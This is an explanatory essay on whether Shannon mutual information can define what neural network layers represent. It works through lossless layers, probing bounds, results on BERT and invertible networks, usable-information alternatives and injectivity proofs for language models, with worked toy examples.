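# Does Shannon Information Show What a Neural Network Represents? Lossless Layers, Untrained Networks and Pervasive Correlation

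## The information criterion and the argument that it is trivial

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a predicted word or a label, by computing a long series of intermediate lists of numbers. Researchers often say that one of these lists represents a property of the input, such as that the subject of the sentence is plural or that the photograph contains a lion. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives an invented example of why such claims need a test. Suppose BERT, Google's 2018 language model, wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. Checking that explanation requires an account of what it takes for a list of numbers to represent a part of speech.

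The simplest account of representation uses information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. On this account, a list of numbers represents a property if it carries enough information about that property. One objection is that almost any list inside almost any network meets this condition, even in untrained networks. Judging this objection requires a few exact definitions.

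### A network as a chain of steps

The first layer of the network computes a state H₁ from the input X, the second computes H₂ from H₁, and so on until the last layer computes the output. A state is the vector of numbers, called activations, at a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has one such vector for every word or word fragment, so one can also speak of the state at a single position. "Full layer" will mean all positions together. A deterministic network adds no noise, so the input and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, completely determine every state. Harding divides the network at the state under study into an upstream system that computes the state from the input and a downstream system that computes the output from the state.

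Probability still applies here because inputs vary. If we draw inputs at random from some collection, the states vary with them, and we can ask how much an observer would learn about the input from seeing a state. The answer depends on the collection and on the whole pattern of states across inputs. A single fixed state has no mutual information with anything, because a quantity that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty.

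### Entropy, mutual information and lossless layers

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a property Z with possible values z, it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

By convention, H followed by a variable in brackets means entropy, and H alone means the states of a network. If a toy network's input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the input has an entropy of 2 bits. Its sign and its size (1 or 2) each have an entropy of 1 bit. The property of being exactly 2 has an entropy of only 0.81 bits, because a guess of "no" is right three times in four.

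Mutual information, or Shannon information, is the average reduction of uncertainty about Z once an observer knows H:

I(Z;H) = H(Z) − H(Z|H),

where H(Z|H) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen the state. Here are three possible first layers for the toy network.

| First layer | States for −2, −1, 1, 2 | Information about the input | About its sign | About its size |
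|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 1 | −5, −2, 4, 7 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| ReLU | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| x² | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component, replaces negative numbers with zero. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the input was negative but cannot tell −2 from −1. A 0 occurs half the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the input's size, so the state carries 1 − ½ = 0.5 bits about the size.

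A layer is injective, or lossless, if different inputs always give different states. Only the first layer in the table is injective, since the input can be recovered from any of its four states. The other two are lossy, but ReLU preserves all the information about the input's sign, and squaring preserves all the information about its size. So the fact that a layer is lossy does not show that it has lost information about any particular property.

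The data processing inequality is the rule that ties the layers together. If H is computed from X alone, H cannot carry more information about any Z than X does. Along the chain this gives

I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;H₁) ≥ I(Z;H₂) ≥ …

Anyone who has H₁ can compute H₂ from it, so H₂ can't contain more information about the size than H₁ does. Suppose a second toy layer follows the ReLU and outputs 1 if the state exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Information about the size falls from 1 bit in the input to 0.5 bits after the ReLU and 0.31 bits after the threshold, and no later layer could raise it.

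The inequality implies only that no layer has more information than its parent. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, overstate this when they write that "every layer has less information than its parent layer". Citing the inequality as proof that every layer keeps all the input's information is also a mistake, because that conclusion requires the layers to be injective. If a layer is lossless, some inverse function computes X from H, so the inequality applies in both directions: I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;X) and I(Z;X) ≤ I(Z;H). The two must therefore be equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument into a theorem about BERT. The theorem's assumptions need separate examination.

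### What a probe measures

Nobody can compute I(Z;H) exactly for a real network, because that would require the true probability of each label given each state; *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) calls the quantity intractable. Researchers instead estimate it with a probe, a classifier that they train to predict a property of the input from the network's state without changing the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers at many points in the same system. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. This work produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but the survey cautions that researchers still have to consider what they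 can legitimately conclude from that presence.

The link from probe to information runs as follows. For each state h the probe gives a probability q(z|h) to each label z. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q(z|h) over the true labels, which is small when the probe puts high probability on the right answer. If the probe's probabilities matched the true ones, p(z|h), the loss would equal H(Z|H), and no predictor that sees only the state can do better than that. Any mismatch adds to the loss the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how far two distributions differ, which is never negative. So the loss is at least H(Z|H), and

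I(Z;H) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

In Pimentel and colleagues' data, the part of speech of an English word, with 16 possible tags, had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a probe predicting it from BERT's state for the word reached a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's state therefore carries at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits, or 94%, subject to sampling error in both estimates. Many studies report the probe's accuracy instead of its loss, but accuracy gives only a loose bound.

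Under this bound, a low loss guarantees that the information is there, but a high loss doesn't show that it is absent, because the probe may be too weak or there may be too little training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude, contrary to common advice at the time, that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex.

This also explains why linear probes can do better at later layers even though, by the inequality, information about the class cannot increase along the way. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes for the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain that a later layer may arrange the same information, or less of it, so that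 a linear probe can separate the classes more easily. The probe's estimate of the information then rises while the true value stays level or falls. In a 24-layer speech model, their linear probes gave the highest estimate of word information in the middle layers. When they retrained all the later layers as one large probe, the estimates were higher than the linear ones, as expected if the linear probes had missed information that was present. Alain and Bengio illustrate the same point with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file, which contains plenty of information but, unlike the picture, would not help someone on the savannah recognize a lion.

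### The information-only criterion

Under the information-only criterion, a state H represents a property Z if I(Z;H) reaches some chosen threshold, with no further condition. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define encoding in almost the same way, as mutual information above some δ greater than zero. In their audit of a benchmark for inferring the intentions of drones from video, they note that any non-trivial correlation satisfies this definition for the networks they audit. They therefore distinguish encoding from decodability, which means that a given family of probes can recover the property, and from use. Harding also holds that a state bears information about a property if their mutual information is high enough, which a successful probe demonstrates. But this is only one of Harding's criteria, alongside use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

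So few people explicitly defend the bare criterion. It persists mostly as a habit of inference, which is older in neuroscience than in machine learning. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the decoder's dictum: if a researcher can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. The dictum is weaker than the criterion, since it concerns evidence for representation and leaves open what representation is. But it is easy to move from one to the other, and Ritchie and colleagues quote neuroscientists who define decoding itself as reading out representational content. In machine learning, the meaning of "represents" also varies. According to *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the claim that a network represents a feature can mean anything from being able to extract a correlated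 signal to being able to steer the model by editing that signal.

The criterion is appealing partly because it can be measured. Given labelled examples, a probe yields a number with a known relation to the mutual information, for any property, layer or network. Mutual information also doesn't depend on the format of the state. Rescaling or mixing the activations by any reversible rule leaves it unchanged, so information spread over thousands of units counts the same as information in one.

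One can also apply the information-only criterion without knowing what the state is for, using a recording and a classifier. By contrast, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that a pattern of brain activity represents something only if it has the function of conveying that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. To apply their definition, one has to find out what the downstream regions do.

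Leaving out function has a drawback, though, which *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* illustrates with the retina. A powerful decoder could probably classify images from retinal recordings, because the retina has information about the whole visual scene, but it does not follow that the retina's main purpose is to classify images.

### The triviality argument

The retina is one case. The argument against the criterion generalises it to every layer of every network.

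1. The layers of a neural network are lossless.
2. Each full layer therefore carries all the information that the input carries about every property.
3. Probes succeed even on untrained networks, that is, networks with the architecture under study and randomly drawn weights.
4. A criterion that every layer of every network passes cannot single out representations.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by applying the inequality in both directions. Suppose a researcher requires 0.9 bits about whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the text carries 1 bit about this, so does every lossless layer, so the raw text and all of these layers pass. If the text carries only half a bit about some other property, every layer fails for that property. The threshold can therefore distinguish between properties, but not between lossless layers. Only parts of a layer, such as the state at one position,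 can differ in whether they pass.

Premise 3 rules out one reply in defense of the criterion, which is that information in the mathematical sense could be scrambled beyond practical recovery, so only information a probe can extract should count. Untrained networks also do well by that standard. When Alain and Bengio fed handwritten digits through a network with random weights, probe error dropped from 8% to 2% along its layers. The test can be just as uninformative for trained networks. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes probes that distinguish spatial navigation problems from Boolean expressions in the model Chameleon-7B. Their accuracy was 1.000 at all 32 layers, although interventions had their effect at layer 5. Perfect accuracy is unsurprising because the two kinds of problem look so different, but since it was the same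 at every layer, it doesn't help identify layer 5.

Premise 1 is open to doubt. ReLU is not injective, as the toy network showed. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured, in nine image classifiers, how much of the variance in a layer's input patches a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. In seven of the nine, the share for filters wider than one pixel fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Their main decoder was linear and worked on one patch at a time, so these figures do not prove that a full layer is lossy, but they are a reason not to assume it is lossless. For language models, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the components of a transformer are not injective over arbitrary inputs, but treats the models as invertible over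 the restricted inputs that matter in practice. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends the premise outright.

Someone could also accept the first three premises and resist the fourth, holding that representation is everywhere or that it comes in degrees. That dispute is about what a notion of representation is supposed to do, and measuring information will not settle it.

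Proofs of injectivity, attempts to recover inputs from states, and estimates of mutual information bear on premises 1 and 2. Experiments on untrained networks and comparisons with baselines (simpler or untrained sources of features) bear on premise 3. Premise 4 depends on philosophical analysis and on interventions that test whether the rest of the network uses the information to produce its output.

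## What the proofs establish, and for which parts of a network

According to Premise 2 of the triviality argument, a lossless layer carries all the information the input carries about every property. The proof is short and valid, but it applies only to complete layers, and Shannon information does not depend on how a layer arranges the information it carries.

### The proof of equality

As the previous section noted, the data processing inequality applies to a lossless layer in both directions. If g is the layer's inverse, so that g(H) = X, then for any property Z

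I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;H) ≥ I(Z;g(H)) = I(Z;X).

The first inequality holds because the network computes H from X, and the second because g computes X from H. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so I(Z;H) = I(Z;X). The proof requires that g exists, but not that anyone can find it or run it in a reasonable time.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the formula for mutual information contains only the probabilities of outcomes, not the outcomes themselves, which makes the result less surprising. An injective layer renames the inputs one-to-one, so it leaves every probability, and therefore the mutual information, unchanged. Merging outcomes can't increase mutual information.

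For a lossy layer, the amount lost is

I(Z;X) − I(Z;H) = I(Z;X|H),

which is the information about Z that an observer who already has the state would still gain from seeing the input. If the layer is injective, the observer can already work out the input and has nothing to gain. But the loss is also zero whenever the layer merges only inputs that have the same probabilities for Z, as ReLU did for the input's sign in the toy network. So injectivity guarantees equality for all properties at once, and equality for one property requires much less.

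Accurate classifiers meet this weaker condition for the label they were trained on. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, consider a network that classifies every training example correctly, which they note is common in practice. Its output determines the label, so it carries H(Z) bits about the label. Earlier layers cannot carry less than the output, and nothing can carry more than H(Z), so every layer carries exactly H(Z). This argument doesn't require injectivity, so even if premise 1 is false for an image classifier, its layers may still be indistinguishable in their information about the label.

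Kolchinsky and colleagues also point out that if each input occurs only once in a dataset, the label is automatically a function of the input. This makes the information-only criterion even easier to pass. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 different photographs, records the results as labels and treats those photographs as the only inputs. Each photograph then determines its label, so every lossless layer carries complete information about the labels, roughly 1 bit. If the researcher instead draws new photographs and makes new tosses, the information is zero. A probe's score on held-out examples would reveal the difference, but the mutual information computed over the fixed collection would not.

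### Pimentel and colleagues' theorem about BERT

Pimentel and colleagues applied this proof to BERT. They assumed that every contextual embedding, the state BERT produces for a word in a sentence, is unique, both across sentences and within each one. Different sentences therefore give different sequences of states, so BERT has an inverse that maps each sequence back to its sentence. Their Theorem 1 states only that BERT's states cannot provide more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does, but its proof, which relies on nothing specific to BERT or to grammar, shows that the two provide the same amount.

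Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption with a counting argument. A finite vocabulary yields only countably many sentences, while the space of real vectors is uncountable, so they argue that two states should be infinitely unlikely to coincide, just as two random draws from a Gaussian distribution would never agree exactly. This shows that all the states could differ, but not that they do in BERT, since a network that sent every sentence to the zero vector would have the same space available. The argument also ignores the limited precision with which computers store activations.

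However, the theorem holds under a weaker assumption than theirs. Two sentences may share a state at their first word as long as their states differ at some other position, because the inverse takes the complete sequence of states as input. The stronger assumption matters only for claims about single positions.

Pimentel and colleagues drew a conclusion about probing itself. They compared BERT's states with what they call a control function, which removes the context and keeps only the identity of the word. The difference in information between the two is the gain. Write S for the sentence, W for the word and Z for the word's part of speech. With a perfect probe the gain is

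I(Z;S) − I(Z;W) = I(Z;S|W),

and BERT does not appear in this expression. Take the word "love", which can be a noun or a verb. If it is a noun half the time in some collection of sentences, and the sentence always settles the matter, then context is worth 1 bit for this word. A perfect probe would find that bit in BERT, in any other lossless model, and in the plain text. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that a perfect probe yields insight into language and none into the representations under study. Under their definition of probing, they called the search for syntax in contextual embeddings "nonsensical", because a researcher knows the answer before running the experiment.

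That conclusion depends on the probe being perfect. The same paper says probing experiments may also be read as showing that BERT makes a sentence's syntactic information easier to extract, and it recommends that future work define ease of extraction rigorously.

### Finite and infinite information

The information a layer has about the whole input, I(X;H), behaves differently from the information it has about a property. The value of I(X;H) depends on whether the inputs are discrete or continuous.

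In a deterministic network, the input determines a layer's state H, so I(X;H) equals the entropy of the states. If the inputs are discrete and the layer is lossless, this is the entropy of the input. For a dataset of 65,536 different, equally likely images, it is 16 bits at every lossless layer, before and after training. Amjad and Geiger (2018) observe in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that as the weights vary, the value can change only where inputs that had different states come to share one, or inputs that shared a state come to have different ones.

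With continuous inputs, the information a layer carries about its input is usually infinite. Suppose the input is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the layer computes its hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Because tanh is strictly increasing, an observer who knows the layer's exact state can recover every binary digit of the input. Each digit adds one bit, and there are infinitely many digits.

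Amjad and Geiger prove this for whole networks. Their Theorem 1 requires that at least part of the input's distribution has a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded region. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must either be smooth with a strictly positive slope, like tanh and the sigmoid, or change distances only by bounded factors, like leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers without removing them. Under these conditions, I(X;H) is infinite at every layer for almost all weights. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weight matrices. The theorem does not cover plain ReLU, which can send a whole region of inputs to zero, so the layer's states may take only finitely many values and the information may be finite.

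The proof rounds each activation to a grid with m steps per unit and lets m grow. For a variable that fills a d-dimensional space, the entropy of the rounded version grows roughly as d log m. Amjad and Geiger show that for almost all weights, a layer's dimension d (in a technical sense that gives a lower bound on this growth) equals the smallest width of any layer up to that point, counting the input, so d is never zero. Once the input is known, the layer's state is a single point, so its rounded version has zero entropy. The gap between the two entropies therefore grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

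A layer can have infinite information about its input without being lossless. Suppose a layer has one unit that computes tanh(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent numbers between 0 and 1. The unit has infinite information about the pair but none about which number is larger, because swapping them doesn't change its output. For any property Z with finitely many values, I(Z;H) can't exceed the entropy H(Z), however large I(X;H) is. An infinite I(X;H) therefore doesn't support either side of the argument over the criterion.

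The equality does extend to continuous variables. The appendix of *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018), a study of smell receptors, derives it directly for smooth invertible maps. Such a map stretches or compresses regions of the space, which changes the probability density by a factor called the Jacobian determinant. Mutual information is an average over the logarithm of a ratio of densities, and the factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The entropy of continuous variables can change under such a map. For example, doubling every activation raises it by one bit per unit.

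Language models belong to the discrete case. Their states are vectors of real numbers, but Pimentel and colleagues note that only countably many sentences can produce them. Digital images are also discrete, so treating them as continuous is an idealisation. Amjad and Geiger warn that when the true mutual information is infinite, an estimate from data reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

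### Scrambled copies and trivial solutions

A lossless layer can be useless. Suppose a layer outputs a random serial number for each sentence in a large collection. The layer is injective, so the number carries all the information the sentence does about its topic, grammar and author's mood. Yet someone who knew the topics of half the numbered sentences could not work out the topics of the other half from their numbers.

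*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical example from cryptography. It compares a text with its encryption under RSA, a widely used scheme, when the public key is known. Someone with unlimited computing power could derive each from the other, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. But people and learning algorithms find it far easier to predict the label from the unencrypted text.

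Encryption is an extreme example, but the same invariance hides differences between ordinary classifiers. Amjad and Geiger imagine four equally likely groups of inputs, two from each class, and two networks that each give a single output between 0 and 1. In the first network, one class lands below 0.5 and the other above it. In the second, each half of the range contains one group from each class. Both outputs carry the full 1 bit about the class, but rounding them at 0.5 leaves 1 bit in the first and 0 in the second. In another of their examples, two networks separate the classes perfectly, but one starts making mistakes when a little noise disturbs the inputs. Mutual information is the same for both because it depends only on whether two states differ, not on how far apart they are.

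The previous section listed independence from format as an advantage of the information-only criterion. This independence also has a drawback. If a well-organised layer represents plurality because it carries 0.9 bits about it, then an encrypted copy of that layer also represents plurality.

One could try to repair the criterion by adding a second information measure. A serial number or an encrypted copy carries information about far more than the property of interest, so perhaps a state represents Z if it carries much information about Z and little about anything else. The information bottleneck method applies this idea by finding a variable T with high I(Z;T) and low I(X;T). On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one might hope that the best compressed variables would merge border collies with golden retrievers well before merging border collies with teapots.

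Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the method cannot be relied on to find such groupings when the label Z is a function of the input X. They define a variable T that equals the label with probability α and equals 0 otherwise. T depends on the input only through the label, so it carries the same amount of information about both, I(X;T) = I(Z;T). This trade-off is optimal because, by the data processing inequality, no variable computed from the input can carry more information about the label than about the input. For example, if the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is one half, T carries 0.31 bits about each. But T compresses the input this far only by replacing the label with 0 at random. Varying α from 0 to 1 gives a trivial solution of this kind for every value of I(X;T) from 0, where T is constant, to H(Z), where T is an exact copy of the label.

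This example is still relevant to deterministic networks, even though they cannot discard information at random. A constant and an exact copy are both deterministic, and Kolchinsky and colleagues show that similar problems affect a variant of the method that replaces I(X;T) with the entropy of T. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with noise added at the bottleneck, and these networks did not learn random mixtures. One network put eight of the ten digits into a single cluster and gave 1 and 7 their own clusters. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently, and any split into clusters of eight, one and one digits would have scored about as well.

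A different repair changes the observer. The encrypted text is as good as the plain text only for someone with unlimited computing power, so Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a chosen family V of predictors. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing the state, and H_V(Z|H) the lowest it can reach with it. Their V-information is

I_V(H→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|H).

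If V contains every possible predictor, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only practical language-processing methods, the encrypted text has almost no information that they can use. Decrypting it creates usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, took a similar view of the theorem about BERT, which they had both helped to prove. They call its conclusion unintuitive and attribute it to mutual information's assumption that the true probabilities are known. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, measures how much a state improves the predictions of a learner with given prior beliefs and a given amount of data. It can be negative. For example, suppose a learner starts out believing that two independent fair coins match with probability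 two thirds. The Shannon information between the coins is 0, but the learner's expected loss in predicting one coin is 1 bit without seeing the other and 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the Bayesian information is −0.085 bits. In their experiments, a learner with very little labelled data did worse with BERT's states than without them. If the learner considers the true distribution possible, the measure converges on Shannon's as the data increase, and the theorem's conclusion holds again.

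The same puzzle has come up outside probing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the rule that deterministic processing cannot increase information as the first of three apparent paradoxes. By that rule, AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself under simple rules, would have learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues also resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing power.

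These measures can distinguish a well-organised state from its scrambled copy, but using them means giving up the claim that Shannon information is enough. Someone has to choose the predictors, or the prior and the amount of data, and the result for a given layer may change with that choice.

### Single units and directions

The equality applies to full layers. Researchers often make claims about something smaller, such as one unit, one direction in activation space, or the state at one word, and the information in these can rise or fall.

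Let x₁ and x₂ be two fair, independent bits, and let Z = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A layer with two units maps (x₁, x₂) to (Z, x₂). The four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) become (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). All four outputs are different, so the layer is lossless, and applying it a second time restores the input.

| | About Z, before | About Z, after | About x₁, before | About x₁, after |
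|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| First unit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second unit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Before the layer, the first unit is x₁. Knowing x₁ alone leaves both values of Z equally likely, so the unit carries 0 bits about Z. After the layer, the first unit is Z, so it carries 1 bit about Z and 0 bits about x₁. An observer can now recover x₁ only by combining both units. The full state carries 1 bit about each of Z and x₁, both before and after the layer.

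A linear probe would perform much better after the layer than before it. Before the layer, no straight line separates the inputs with Z = 1 from those with Z = 0, and a linear probabilistic classifier (logistic regression) can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each value of Z every time, for a loss of 1 bit. After the layer, it can read Z from the first unit with almost no loss. V-information for this family of probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information in the full state does not change.

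The data processing inequality still holds here because it compares a state with everything the network computed it from. The new first unit is computed from both old units, so it can carry at most the 1 bit in the full old state. In general, according to Kolchinsky and colleagues, the inequality applies to any set of neurons that all information must pass through on its way from the input to the output. Some architectures have skip connections, which carry activations around one or more layers. In a transformer, for example, each block adds its result to the vector it received, so the result before that addition is only part of such a set.

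The zeros in the table depend on exact arithmetic with exact weights, so they don't show that single units usually carry little information. If the first unit before the layer is changed from x₁ to x₁ + 0.001x₂, its four possible values are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, which are all different, so the unit now carries the full bit about Z. The direction x₁ + x₂ also carries it, since the sum is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Every direction except the two axes gives 1 bit about Z in this example. When inputs are discrete and activations have unlimited precision, one real number can encode a whole input, and a tiny weight is enough to take a unit from no information to complete information. A little noise would erase the information added by the 0.001x₂ term but would have almost no effect on what can be read from a unit whose values are 0 and 1. The exact Shannon quantity can therefore be even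 less informative for single units than for layers, unless one specifies a level of noise or precision.

### Single positions

In a transformer, researchers most often probe the state at one token (a word or word fragment). At the input, this state depends only on the token and its position in the sequence. In Pimentel and colleagues' example, the input vector for "love" is not enough to determine whether the word is a noun or a verb. Attention, which combines information across positions, then adds vectors computed from other words, so the state at "love" can then contain the missing information. The full layer gains no information from this step, because the other words were already represented elsewhere in it.

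When a probe's score on full layers improves with depth, the information has become easier to extract. An improving score at a single position may also mean that information has arrived from other positions.

A single state can keep gaining information from layer to layer only until it is itself lossless, which is a separate claim from the layer being lossless. If Pimentel and colleagues' assumption holds at some layer of BERT, each state there already identifies its complete sentence and has nothing further to gain. For left-to-right models, which read each token together with only the tokens before it, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that the state at the last token alone identifies the whole prompt for almost all weights. The proof uses one attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism, to bring the first token that differs between two prompts to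 the last position. In exact arithmetic, one layer of attention may therefore be enough to bring in everything, and later improvements in a probe's score would again mean only that the information had become easier to extract. The paper leaves to future work an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that one state.

Left-to-right models place a firm limit on what a position can carry about the text that follows it. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. Calling that state H_t, the inequality gives

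I(Z;H_t) ≤ I(Z;X₁,…,X_t),

with equality if the state identifies those tokens. This holds at every depth. If Z is a later word, the state can carry information about it only to the extent that the earlier text makes it predictable. Suppose an earlier word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a later word repeats it nine times in ten and is otherwise the opposite. If nothing else in the earlier text bears on the later word, a state between the two can carry at most 0.53 bits about it. If the later word is the result of an independent coin toss, the state carries 0 bits, and no amount of training can change that. BERT's states have no such limit, because BERT computes each of them from the whole sentence.

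## Whether real networks keep all their input

A lossless layer keeps all the information in the input, but proving this does not show that any real network has lossless layers. Engineers can design a network so that every layer is reversible. The evidence that ordinary language models have lossless layers comes from tests on particular models and a theorem about randomly drawn weights. Many image classifiers contain steps that can discard part of the input.

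### Networks built to be invertible

A residual network (ResNet), a common design for image classifiers, computes each new state y by adding the output of a small network F to the old state x, so y = x + F(x). This step can lose information. For example, if F(x) = −x, every input gives zero.

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, changed the step to make it reversible. Their aim was to save memory, because training normally requires a computer to store every layer's activations, and a reversible network can recompute them instead. Their network, RevNet, splits the state into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and applies a step known as additive coupling:

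y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

To reverse it, one computes x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁), which is possible because y₁ is part of the output, and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂).

Neither F nor G has to be invertible. Let F(x) = x², which gives 4 for both −2 and 2, and let G(x) = ReLU(x − 5). The state (3, −2) then gives y₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and y₂ = −2 + 2 = 0. The inverse step starts from (7, 0) and gives x₂ = 0 − 2 = −2, then x₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. This works because the step only adds to each half a number that can be recomputed from the other half and subtracted.

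RevNet misclassified 23.10% of ImageNet images, compared with 23.01% for a ResNet of about the same size. However, a handful of RevNet's layers were not invertible. They lowered the resolution by skipping positions in the image, which Gomez and colleagues note discards information.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (*i-RevNet*, 2018) replaced those layers with a step that rearranges the numbers. Each two-by-two block of neighbouring positions becomes one position with four times as many numbers, which lowers the resolution but keeps every number. The resulting network is invertible from the image up to the last layer before the class scores.

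| Network | Lossless by design up to the last layer | ImageNet error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | No | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wide version | Yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, small version | Yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The i-RevNet results show that a network can classify images well without progressively discarding irrelevant detail, although many researchers at the time believed that classifiers succeed by doing so. The wide version needed about seven times as many parameters as the ResNet to match it, and the small version made more errors, so the results don't show that a network can keep all its input without a drawback. Jacobsen and colleagues think more engineering could narrow the gap.

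The older belief rested partly on the difficulty of reconstructing images from deep layers. But i-RevNet is also hard to invert by ordinary methods. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how its final state responds to small changes in a photograph, and found that 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions of change accounted for 97% of the total squared response. Most small changes to the photograph therefore barely change the state, so a search for the matching photograph would be unreliable. The exact inverse, which uses only subtraction and reshuffling, still reproduced ImageNet photographs with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. Poor reconstruction, including in the linear reconstructions by Spiridonov and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that information has been lost.

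Jacobsen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on i-RevNet's layers to distinguish 100 ImageNet classes, and accuracy rose with depth, much as it did in a ResNet. The full layers of i-RevNet all have the same information about the class, but the classifiers received averages over all positions in the image. Averaging loses information, so the averages from deeper layers could have had more information about the class. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that only the format of the information improved.

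### The injectivity theorem

Language models do not use coupling. A transformer block adds its result to the old state, as a ResNet does, and its normalisation steps map many different vectors to the same vector. This design does not guarantee that a layer is lossless, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that left-to-right models are injective for almost all weights. The proof fixes the prompts and treats the weights as the variable.

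Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final state at the last token of s when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

and the prompts collide, meaning that they give the same state, exactly when h(θ) = 0.

The model's components are real-analytic functions, meaning that near every point a convergent power series gives their values. Multiplication, the exponentials in attention and smooth activation functions such as tanh are all real-analytic, and so is any finite combination of them, including h. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region must be zero everywhere. ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for every negative number but not for positive ones. For h, this means that either the prompts collide whatever the weights are, or the weights at which they collide have measure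 zero, so they take up no volume in the space of all weights.

One setting of the weights that gives the prompts different final states is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ at the last token, switching off every block works, because the final state is then the input vector for that token and its position. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can carry the differing token to the end, as the previous section described.

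Suppose a toy model has one weight w, and two prompts give the states w and w². The states collide only if w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly either value. A real model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the weights that make at least one pair collide still form a set of measure zero. A model with randomly drawn weights is therefore injective with probability one.

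Training could in principle move the weights to values where two prompts collide. Gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. If the loss in the toy model is w²/2, its gradient is w, and each step replaces w with (1 − η)w. If η = 1, every starting weight lands on 0, where the two prompts collide. If η is between 0 and 1, each step only shrinks the distribution of weights towards 0, and the probability of landing exactly on 0 or 1 remains zero.

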